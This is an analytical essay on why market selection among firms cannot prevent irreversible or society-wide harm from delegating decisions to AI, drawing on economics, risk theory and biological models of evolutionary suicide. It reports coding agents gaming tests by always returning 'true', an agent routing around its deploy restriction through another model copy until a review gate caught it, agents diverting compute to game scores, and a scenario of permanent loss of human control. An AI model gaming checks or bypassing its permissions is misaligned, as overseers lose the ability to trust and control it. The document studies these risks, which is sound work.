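# Why firm-level selection cannot guard against irreversible societal catastrophe from AI delegation

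## How markets correct failing firms, and what AI delegation asks of them

In a market economy, firms compete for customers, staff and capital. Firms with better results grow, while those with worse results shrink, close or pass to new owners. This process, called firm-level selection, resembles natural selection in biology and does not require an official to decide which firms should survive.

AI delegation means giving AI systems decisions or control that people used to hold, with little or no human check on each decision. Market selection can correct some of the resulting failures, because a firm that delegates too much and whose systems fail should lose money and give way to a more careful rival. It is much less clear that selection works for failures that nobody can reverse, that affect everyone at once, or that harm people who never dealt with the firm.

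### AI delegation in an ordinary firm

Software companies are the clearest example. A programmer who wants to change a product writes new code and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. A colleague usually reads the code before the merge. This code review catches mistakes and keeps a second person informed about how the product works. The firm then deploys the code, and customers start to run it.

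AI coding agents, programs that write and change code over many steps with little supervision, now produce much of this code, and a few firms have stopped reading it. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how an AI team at the security software company StrongDM works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team found early on that agents cheated on simple tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". It therefore wrote scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model judges whether the software satisfies these scenarios, which the team runs by the thousands each hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive. StrongDM still checks its software, and people still shape the scenarios, but no person reviews each change. Willison (2026),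 in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, found this striking because the product manages who may use which systems, and security software is where one would least expect unread code.

Most firms have not gone that far. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote, and 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code without understanding every detail, so a firm can keep human review in place without that review being thorough.

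Human review of agent-written code has become more common in some projects. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the usual rate for human-written changes. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, in another sample, 58% of the reviewed agent-written changes were reviewed only by agents. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse depending on who counts as an independent reviewer. Public projects also face less commercial pressure than firms do.

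That pressure is mostly about speed. Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude, the company's AI model, writes about 80% of the code they merge. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or critical code and has people check a sample of the automated approvals. An earlier company post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, had described approval as "still a human call".

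A firm that has a person read every change ships later than a rival that does not, and Willison notes that a competitor may be able to copy a new feature with a few hours of agent work. Firms can feel pressure to delegate even if not all of them would gain from it. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes part of the rush to adopt AI to executives' fear of missing out on the productivity that AI companies report, although the consultancy Bain found only modest savings from AI in programming.

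Delegation may also make ordinary failures rarer. According to Clinton, the software firm Intercom approves 19% of its changes automatically, and its downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. Anthropic sells the tools involved, so this is not a neutral example. Still, if the figures are typical, a firm that delegates will often look better run than one that does not, and anyone arguing against relying on markets has to account for that.

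### Removal, imitation and deterrence

Markets can correct firms in three ways, which differ in timing. The classic account of one of these, removal, is Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). It starts from a problem with the textbook picture of firms that maximise profit. Under uncertainty, each action has a spread of possible outcomes and nobody can know which one will follow, so managers cannot choose actions by the rule "maximise profit". An economist can still predict which firms will last, because survival depends on the profits firms actually make, whatever their managers intended.

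Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky and had no foresight, though an onlooker might call them wise. This kind of selection depends very little on managers' foresight. It requires enough variety among firms, and results that separate the firms that chose well from those that chose badly.

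A firm's survival also depends on doing better than its actual rivals. As Alchian puts it, the award in a race goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". A loss that hits a firm and its rivals equally therefore doesn't drive any particular one of them out of the market.

Markets remove failing firms, and the survivors' practices then spread by imitation. Alchian argues that managers who cannot calculate the best course copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. They know that their position relative to competitors is crucial, and copying spares them decisions that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. This describes the spread of coding agents fairly well. But the success that managers copy may owe a good deal to luck. In an example Alchian borrows from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours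 a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success therefore proves little unless we know how many players started and what risks they took.

Suppose that dropping human review saves money every year but carries a 1% yearly chance of ruin. Of a hundred firms that drop it, about ninety will still be trading after ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904), all with lower costs than their cautious rivals. A manager who copies successful firms will copy these, because the savings are visible immediately while the danger may not be visible until much later, if ever. In a survey Kerner reports, 30% of respondents said that their organisations track their AI use in tokens, the units of text that models process, but only 22% said that they track defects that reach customers.

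Firms also learn from their own losses. Alchian is doubtful about such trial and error, because a firm must be able to tell a success from a failure, and in a changing environment it often has nothing to compare its result with. Sometimes, though, the failure is clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of checkout for hours. A senior executive then told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to deployments in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them, but whatever the cause, the correction came after the failures.

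Deterrence occurs before any loss, when a firm changes its behaviour because it foresees one. Alchian mentions it only in passing, when he writes that drastic action can come from "the desire to avoid impending failure". A bank that demands better controls before lending, a customer who inspects a supplier before signing, and a manager's own fear of bad publicity can all deter recklessness.

Anthropic's restrictions on its own agents are an example of acting in advance. Clinton describes an agent that investigates faults but is not allowed to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it asked another copy of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate that the company had already put in place caught the attempt.

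Unlike removal and imitation, deterrence can work before there is a result. But it works only if somebody foresees the loss and the firm expects to bear a good part of it.

### What kind of failure?

How much the waiting matters depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent erased a live website and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with the hosting company's help, so the harm was reversible. Harm is irreversible when nobody can feasibly restore society to its earlier state. A bankrupt firm may never return, but if other firms take over its work, society has lost little that it cannot replace.

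How far the harm spreads also matters. A private ruin destroys only the firm that caused it, while a shared loss hurts that firm and its rivals equally. Many real failures fall between the two, hurting the firm at fault most but also harming others.

Market correction also depends on who bears the harm. Owners, lenders, workers and customers can withdraw their money, labour or business from a firm that harms them. Third parties have nothing to withdraw, so harm to them may never appear in the firm's accounts unless the law makes the firm pay.

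The ruin of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was almost purely private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), found that Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the automated system that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 customer orders, the system sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error, but nobody acted on them. No second technician had reviewed the installation, according to the SEC's order as quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*.

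Knight's system was conventional software, not AI, but it likewise made decisions too fast for a person to check each one. Knight needed about $400 million from outside investors within days to stay in business, and it merged with another trading firm, Getco, in July 2013. The faulty orders temporarily disturbed other companies' share prices, but Knight bore most of the loss. Its rivals kept trading, and other firms could learn from its mistake in installing code. The SEC's $12 million penalty came more than a year after the error and was small compared with the trading loss.

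A software outage across many firms is harder to classify. Suppose a large cloud provider lets an AI agent change a system that thousands of businesses depend on, and the change stops them all for a day. Engineers can restore the service, but some sales are lost for good. Customers bear most of the harm, and they can switch providers if another one doesn't have the same fault. Selection has time to work here, but it is less accurate than in Knight's case, because careful firms lose money along with the careless one.

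A chemical leak poses a different problem. Suppose a plant's control system releases toxic gas over a nearby town. The harm is local, but the deaths are permanent, and the victims may never have bought anything from the company. Its customers received a product that worked, so although some may stop buying in disgust, they have suffered no loss of their own that would drive them away.

The last case is a permanent loss of human control over key institutions. Banks, courts, power companies and ministries might hand more and more decisions to AI systems and let go the people who used to make them, then find that they cannot take the decisions back, because nobody still understands the work or because the systems prevent it. No society has gone through this, so the case rests on argument.

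One ingredient of such a catastrophe, the loss of human understanding, exists in a mild form. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Anthropic's coding tool, and that the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the tool in mind. A software team can tolerate this because it can return to an earlier version or start again, and its customers can go elsewhere. A society that had lost control of its main institutions could not return to an earlier version, and no competitor could take its place. Alchian's travellers drive separate cars, so one can run out of petrol without stopping the others, but this loss of control would affect everyone.

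| Case | Can anyone undo the harm? | How far does it reach? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading loss (Knight Capital) | Yes for society, no for the firm | Mostly one firm | Mainly owners |
| Software outage | Mostly, within hours or days | Many firms at once | Mainly customers |
| Chemical leak | Not the deaths | A town | Mainly third parties |
| Permanent loss of human control | No | A whole society | Everyone |

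Removing failed firms can protect society in the case of the trading loss, because the market survives the firm and other traders can learn from its failure. It cannot protect against the permanent loss of control, because it would begin only after the event it was meant to prevent. The outage and the leak are less clear, because the harm is limited enough for a society to recover and learn, but much of it falls on others rather than the firm at fault.

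## The case that market punishment comes too late

Some writers who expect AI systems to run much of the economy also expect competition to keep those systems under control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, discusses A-corps, which are companies that AI agents would run. It predicts that "when incentives fail, selection takes over", as developers come to build models less likely to ruin their companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar prediction about ordinary businesses in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense".

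These predictions are plausible for failures like Knight Capital's, which ruin one firm and leave the market working. The argument that market punishment comes too late concerns other failures. It has five premises:

1. Markets remove a firm, and other firms learn from its fate, only after it has failed.
2. AI delegation could cause failures that are irreversible, that hit all firms alike, or that harm third parties.
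3. After an irreversible harm to a whole society, nobody can use the lesson.
4. A loss that hits all firms equally leaves careless firms no worse placed against their careful rivals.
5. Harm to third parties costs a firm nothing unless somebody makes it pay.

Society therefore cannot rely on firm-level selection to prevent such failures. Premise 2 is the least certain, since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, but the argument assumes only that one could.

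Premises 3, 4 and 5 do not depend on each other. An outage that stops every bank for a day is reversible, but it gives no bank an advantage over another. A chemical leak may cost the company little even though many people survive to learn from it. A permanent loss of human control would bring all three problems, so a defender of markets has to answer all three premises.

### No later round

Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn what went wrong and can use that knowledge in a later decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it cannot work for the worst disasters. He sorts risks by how many people they would affect and whether the victims could recover. He calls a risk endurable if people could repair the damage or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. An existential risk is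 both global and terminal. For such risks, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so nobody can wait to see what happens, limit the damage and do better next time. He repeated the point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

People have lived through many car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and their attitudes to risk come from that experience. Bostrom warns that institutions shaped by this experience may not suit a danger that nobody has faced before.

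For example, before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to act on what they know. Calculation was the only safe way to find out, since the test itself would have caused the catastrophe if the worry had been correct.

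Bostrom's argument also covers disasters that humanity survives, because one of his classes of existential disaster is a permanent block on humanity's development. A permanent loss of human control could be a disaster of this kind, even if people understood very well which decisions they should have kept for themselves.

Premise 3, however, holds in full only when the harm reaches everyone who could have used the lesson. Permanent harm alone does not meet this condition. The deaths from a chemical leak are permanent, but the next town can still insist on better valves. People can learn from the first of these smaller disasters, though they can argue about whether the harm is an acceptable way to learn.

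This reasoning rules out removal and imitation as protection against a global, terminal harm, but not deterrence. A firm that foresaw the catastrophe might hold back, depending on what it stands to lose and how much its own conduct changes the odds.

### Why a shared loss leaves careless firms ahead

A loss that everyone shares would not correct careless firms, even if society could recover from it and suffer it repeatedly. The replicator equation, a standard mathematical description of selection, shows why. Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) gives the equation for any number of competing types, but this argument needs only two.

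Let x be the share of the market's capital that delegating firms hold. They grow at rate a, and careful firms grow at rate b. The average growth rate is then m = xa + (1 − x)b. The delegators' share changes at x times the gap between their own growth and the average:

dx/dt = x(a − m) = x(1 − x)(a − b)

If a shared loss takes the same amount, L, off every firm's growth, delegators grow at a − L and the average falls to m − L, so the gap between the two is still a − m. Likewise, slowing every runner equally in Alchian's race does not change who wins.

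A loss that falls equally on all firms does not affect which firms gain share, even if delegating firms are its only cause. Hofbauer and Sigmund write the payoffs as a table in which each row is a type and each column is the type it meets. They note that adding the same number to every entry in one column does not alter the equation for how each type's share changes. For firms, the delegators' column contains what delegating firms do to every firm, themselves included. An equal loss throughout that column therefore has no effect on who gains share, even though the loss to each firm grows as delegation spreads.

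Suppose delegating firms grow at 10% a year and have a 3% yearly chance of private ruin, so that as a group they grow at about 7%, while careful firms grow at 2%. The ratio of delegating to careful capital then grows at about 5% a year. If delegators start with 10% of the market, the ratio starts at one to nine and has to rise ninefold for them to reach half, which takes ln 9 / 0.05, or about 44 years.

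Suppose also that delegation creates a yearly chance of shared catastrophe equal to 1% multiplied by the delegators' market share. That chance is 0.1% a year at the start and 0.5% when delegators hold half the market. Over the 44 years, the cumulative chance is about 11%. Over a century, it reaches 42%, and delegators hold 94% of the market if no catastrophe has occurred.

| Yearly chance of private ruin for a delegating firm | Yearly chance of catastrophe if all firms delegate | Delegators' share after 44 years | Chance of catastrophe by then |
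|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 1% | 50% | 11% |
| 3% | 5% | 50% | 44% |
| 9% | 1% | 7% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.9% |

In the first three rows, the danger of catastrophe rises fiftyfold, but the delegators' share after 44 years stays the same, as it would at any level of danger. Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for an extreme outcome of this kind, in which selection among individuals drives a viable population to extinction.

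Private ruin does change the result. If 9% of delegators are ruined each year, they grow at only 1% as a group, less than the careful firms' 2%, so selection favours caution. The dividing line in this example is 8%, the difference between the two groups' growth rates before ruin. If careful firms sometimes fail too, the delegators' failure rate has to exceed theirs by more than 8 percentage points for selection to favour caution.

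Even then, the protection can be slow. With private ruin at 9%, the delegators' share shrinks so gradually that the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is still 10%. With private ruin at 20%, the total is less than 1%. Selection that favors careful firms protects society only if ruin removes careless firms quickly compared with the rate at which they endanger everyone else.

The numbers are invented, and the equation simplifies a good deal. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that it assumes an infinitely large population or describes an average over many populations. Luck matters more in an industry with only a few firms. If three reckless firms each have a 9% yearly chance of ruin, the chance that at least one survives ten years is 77%, and any survivor will have grown to two and a half times its original size.

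Real losses are also seldom equal. If an outage costs a careless firm 6% of its capital and a careful firm with a backup system 4%, the careful firm gains a relative advantage of about two percentage points. Selection acts on that difference, not on the 4% that both firms lost. A catastrophe that ends the market altogether leaves no difference between firms for selection to act on.

### What a far-sighted owner would do

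The firms in this example react only to results. Suppose instead that every owner understands the danger exactly. If a delegating firm with 1% of the market's capital returned to human control, the yearly chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.01 percentage points, and the firm's annual growth would fall by five percentage points. The owner would gain from this only if they valued avoiding the catastrophe at about 500 times what the firm is worth. An owner thinking of their family might well value it that highly, but an investor who looks only at returns would not. For a firm with half the market's capital, the threshold falls to ten times the firm's worth.

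Bostrom describes lower existential risk as a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it, so markets may supply too little of it.

Pinter (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this problem in a whole economy. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns the agent a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent gives some weight to the firm's profit as well as to the score. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

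In this model, prices somewhat discourage agents from diverting capacity. When agents divert a lot of it, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then brings in more profit, so an agent has more reason to return to it. This pressure operates before any disaster or bankruptcy, so it is a better answer to the objection that market punishment comes too late than the removal of failed firms is.

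Market pressure can weaken as the danger grows. A likely common loss lowers the profit an agent can expect from useful work but does not change its score. Investors allow for the danger when they decide how much AI capacity to install, but each takes its probability as given because no single investor's choice changes it noticeably. In the one-industry version of the model, Pinter finds that, under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off.

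That result doesn't always hold. In an example with two industries, the market installs too little AI capacity in one of them, because more capacity there would lead agents in the other industry to do more useful work. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values to put into the one-industry model. Their central answers implied little diversion and little extra danger, though adverse scenarios implied much larger losses. Guesses by language models are weak evidence about the real economy. Pinter's model supports the claim that market discipline exists but leaves out the part of the risk that each firm imposes on all the others. It doesn't support the broader claim that markets always fail here.

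### Harm that never reaches the accounts

A failure may also harm outsiders without harming the firm's rivals. The same delegating firms grow five percentage points a year faster than careful ones, after accounting for the risk of their own ruin. If their conduct causes outsiders expected harm each year worth 20% of the firms' own capital, and the firms pay for only a fraction f of that harm, their advantage is 5 − 20f percentage points.

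Careless firms that pay for a tenth of the harm they cause still grow three points faster than careful firms, even though the harm to outsiders is four times as large as the growth they gain. They reach half the market in 73 years, compared with 44 years if they paid for none of it. Selection turns against them only when f, the share of the harm they pay for, is above a quarter. Foresight does not help much either, because an owner who cares only about profit will count just the tenth the firm pays for, however clearly they foresee the harm.

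*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a variable much like f, called the "priced liability wedge", which measures how much the risk from unchecked AI work affects a firm's profits. Insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules and damage to reputation raise the wedge, and firms then spend more on checking. Firms that run many agents also have more reason to check them, because their total exposure is larger. Where the wedge is small, a firm does best by deploying unmonitored agents and leaving everyone else to bear the harm from rare disasters.

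According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is particularly hard to make firms pay for harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. One of its examples is an AI system that lets people create sexual images of somebody without consent. The cost of developing the product does not include the harm to the victims. Meanwhile, a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

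*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) provides direct evidence that investors treat harm to outsiders differently. It studies 40 announcements of penalties by British financial regulators between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators at that time normally said nothing in public until a case was over, so a single announcement revealed both the misconduct and the fine. The change in share price therefore showed fairly cleanly how investors judged the news.

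When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, for instance through mis-selling financial products, the firm's shares fell by 2.62% over three days, relative to what the market's movement would predict. When it had harmed third parties, for instance through weak controls on money laundering, the shares rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Fines do not explain the gap, since the average fine was slightly larger, relative to the firm's value, in the third-party cases. Across all 40 cases, the damage to reputation was nearly nine times the size of the fines, so market punishment can be severe, but it fell on firms that had wronged the people they traded with.

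Only 14 of the cases involved third parties, and most of the firms were financial companies, whose misconduct is very different from a chemical leak. Pollution is a closer comparison. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated that result and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. For this kind of harm, investors seem to lower a firm's value by roughly the amount of its legal penalties. Where the law imposes no penalty, f may be close to zero.

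### When the same habits also ruin firms

Selection can still protect society by accident. Suppose a firm lets AI agents change its systems unchecked, and the resulting outages drive away its customers. The same habit would eventually have led the firm to hand over something far more dangerous, but bankruptcy removes the habit first. This works only if the habits that risk catastrophe also ruin firms, often and early enough to outweigh the faster growth those habits bring.

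Some AI failures do hurt the firm responsible. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports that AI incidents at five American financial companies coincided with an average short-term loss of 21% on their shares. Companies with such incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without. Five companies are too few to show how often AI failures are ruinous, or whether the incidents caused the financial weakness.

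The link may also weaken as AI improves. A bank whose AI systems make excellent lending decisions will have few failures for the market to punish. It can dismiss the staff who used to make those decisions, report higher profits each year, and end up unable to operate without the systems. Careless delegation that causes outages might ruin many firms without this kind of delegation ruining any, even though this is the kind that leads towards a permanent loss of human control.

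Fear of bankruptcy does not always make firms more careful either. A start-up can fail because a rival beats it to market, not only because its AI causes damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for companies developing the most advanced AI, the pressure to survive adds to the pressure to win, so they take even less care over rare, extreme risks, further below the efficient level. As evidence of neglect, it cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

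In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell and colleagues (2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace were less likely to survive and survived for less time. The organisations with the best initial prospects gained most from not providing a safe workplace. According to Oregon State University, where one of the researchers worked, an organisation counted as surviving if it was still operating, even under a new owner.

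Workers, unlike third parties, can leave a firm, yet the market still failed to eliminate the firms that injured them. The university's announcement, *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* (2020), acknowledges that the study's data could not explain why organisations with injury claims lasted longer, and that some businesses manage to be both safe and competitive. Injuries to single workers are also far smaller than the disasters at issue here. But the finding counts against a general assumption that careless firms fail first.

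### Are reckless firms too incompetent to be dangerous?

A related reply is that recklessness and incompetence go together. On this view, a firm that ignores serious dangers will also write bad software and lose money, so it will fail long before it can harm a whole society.

Self-driving cars are the best example of the market punishing unsafe companies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results, and by 2025 it was about to shut down. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla had also been aggressive and faced lawsuits, though its fate was still open when they wrote. They believe that safety was part of the reason for commercial success. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence.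 Governments take away licences, so the example is partly evidence for regulation.

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that cutting corners often makes a firm more competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies paid settlements and damaged their brands, but they are still giants in very competitive industries.

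The survival of Volkswagen and Boeing cannot show that recklessness usually benefits a firm. People remember these cases partly because the companies are so large, and small reckless firms that went bankrupt don't get the same attention. The cases do show that a firm can be very good at making and selling its product while being careless, or worse, about a particular danger. Much of the harm also fell on people who had bought nothing from either company: people who breathed the polluted air and passengers on aircraft that airlines had bought.

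The reply is right that a firm that cannot make its AI systems work at all is unlikely to end up running banks or power grids. The firms able to cause a catastrophe will therefore be those that already satisfy their customers and investors. Their market success is evidence that they are competent at whatever those people can observe, but much weaker evidence of how they handle a danger that has never materialised, unless smaller failures have given warning of it.

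Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this objection. They write that a company might be so large and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and want policy to keep power dispersed and society resilient so that no single firm's failure can do that much damage.

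## When selection drives a whole population to ruin: evidence from biology

As the market example showed, selection among firms does nothing about a loss they all share. Biologists have studied the extreme form of this problem, evolutionary suicide, using models, laboratory experiments and fossils. They have also found reasons why it does not always happen, some of which apply to firms better than others.

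### From Haldane to evolutionary suicide

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane recognised in 1932 that natural selection can harm a species whose members compete with one another, although Darwin had claimed that it "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself" (quoted in Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004, *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*). In a rare and scattered species, Haldane wrote, selection makes organisms better at coping with their surroundings, but once the species is dense its members "inevitably begin to compete with one another". *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) illustrates his point with plants that compete for light. A taller plant shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, and all the plants end up spending resources on tall stems, which may weaken the population as a whole.

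In 1994, the ecologists Matsuda and Abrams showed mathematically that adaptation could drive a prey species extinct. Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, call this the earliest example and explain how it works. A prey animal that spends more time looking for food has more young but meets more predators. The number of predators stays the same because they have other food, and each predator needs time to eat what it has caught.

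When the danger is high, a prey animal does better by hiding more. The predators then catch less, so at any moment more of them are hunting and fewer are eating. This raises the risk to each prey animal and gives it more reason to hide. As hiding increases, births fall until the population can no longer replace its losses and crashes.

Each animal in this model becomes more careful, so evolutionary suicide can happen without greed or recklessness. It requires behaviour that helps one individual while making things worse for the others, as well as rather particular conditions. Vitale and Kisdi show that the prey cannot destroy itself in this way if the predators live on that prey alone, since a shrinking prey population would then support fewer predators. It also cannot happen if predators need no time to handle their catch.

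Parvinen's *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) reviews models of this kind. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and the usual explanation is that their environment changed and they failed to adapt. Parvinen proposes that some may instead have died out because of how they did adapt.

### How harvesting harder leads to collapse

Parvinen and Dieckmann's model has a resource, such as a plant, and consumers that live on it. Let N be the density of the resource, C the density of the consumers, and s the intensity with which each consumer harvests. If all consumers harvest equally hard, the two populations change as follows:

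dN/dt = N(aN/(1 + N) − d − kN) − sNC

dC/dt = esNC − (m + qC)C

In the first equation, the resource gains from births and loses from deaths, from crowding (kN) and from harvesting (sNC). Its birth rate per head, aN/(1 + N), is low when the resource is scarce. Biologists call this an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when few others are around, for instance because they struggle to find mates. In the second equation, consumers turn their harvest into offspring with efficiency e. They die at a basic rate m, and at an extra rate qC from competing with each other.

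Parvinen and Dieckmann choose a = 18, d = 1, k = 8, e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and q = 6. With these values and no consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if its density falls below 0.125.

Now suppose that one mutant consumer harvests at a different intensity, s′. Its invasion fitness is the rate at which its descendants multiply while they are still too rare to affect anyone else:

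r = es′N − m − qC

The existing consumers have set the levels of N and C. Their own numbers are steady, so for them esN − m − qC = 0. Subtracting one from the other gives

r = e(s′ − s)N

This is positive whenever s′ is greater than s, so a consumer that harvests harder than the rest always gains, however depleted the resource is. It keeps all of its extra harvest, while all consumers share the damage to the resource equally.

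Selection thus keeps raising s. Setting both equations to zero gives the levels at which the two populations can stay constant:

| Harvesting intensity s | Resource, stable level | Resource, unstable level | Consumers at the stable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
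| 5 | none | none | none |

At the stable level, the populations recover from a small disturbance. At the unstable level, a small disturbance sends them either back to the stable level or to extinction. As consumers harvest more intensively, the two levels move towards each other, until they meet and disappear at an intensity of about 4.283. Above that intensity, consumers and resource die out from any starting point.

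The number of consumers more than doubles as harvesting intensity rises from 1 to 3, and falls only after that. Just before the collapse, the resource still stands at 29% of its unharvested level. Selection favors heavier harvesting right up to the collapse. When everyone harvests at 4.28, a mutant that harvests at 4.30 still has a positive invasion fitness of about 0.006. Its descendants replace the others, and then everything dies.

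This happens even without the harm that consumers do each other directly, which Parvinen and Dieckmann remove by setting q to zero. Selection then favors the consumer that can live on the smallest supply of the resource. Each new type is better at this than the last, and the population still destroys itself, at an intensity of about 0.224. They remark that the most efficient consumer "may indeed be too efficient". Anyone who expects competition to leave the best-run firms in charge should take this version seriously, because its winners are the most efficient consumers.

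### Why the end has to be sudden

In both versions, a gradual change in behaviour ends in a sudden extinction. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, showed that evolutionary suicide can occur only if the extinction is sudden. If a population would shrink smoothly to zero as a trait approached some limit, selection would push the trait away from that limit.

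This is because a population very close to such a limit is so small that it barely affects its surroundings, so each individual lives in a nearly empty world. There, mutants slightly further back on the safe side can multiply and mutants beyond the limit die out, so selection moves the population away from the limit.

The Allee effect prevents this rescue in the harvesting model. When the two levels meet, consumers are still plentiful, and each still gains by taking more. Once the collapse starts, consumer numbers fall too slowly to keep the resource from dropping below the level from which it can recover.

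So evolutionary suicide requires a threshold, and a shared resource that merely gets worse as firms use it is not enough. Human skill might have such a threshold. Suppose accountants learn their work from older accountants, and each firm saves money by replacing its own with AI. Below some number, there may be too few accountants left to train the next generation, and the skill would then disappear even if firms wanted it back. Whether any important skill behaves like this is an open question. A catastrophe like the one in the earlier market example is already sudden, so it needs no such feedback.

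### Bacteria that cheat

Models can only show that something is possible. The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that survives famine by cooperating. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) describes how starving cells gather in groups of tens of thousands to build a structure called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores, and the others die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants cheat by producing more than their share of spores in mixed groups, though they produce few on their own.

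Fiegna and Velicer's *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (2003) tested where this leads. They mixed cheating strains with a normal, cooperative strain and took each mixture through several rounds of starvation and regrowth, counting both types after every stage. The mixtures ended in four different ways:

- The cheaters became common and stayed so, with little effect on the size of the population.
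- The cheaters persisted, but only after the whole population had crashed.
- The cheaters died out and the cooperators survived.
- Everyone died.

The total extinctions are the clearest laboratory case of evolutionary suicide. Cheaters spread at the cooperators' expense until the group could no longer make enough spores to survive a famine. In other mixtures, only the cheaters died, so selection corrected the problem. Cheaters depend on cooperators to make spores, so a crash can hurt cheaters more than cooperators. This resembles private ruin among firms, except that the crash that removed the cheaters also put the cooperators at risk.

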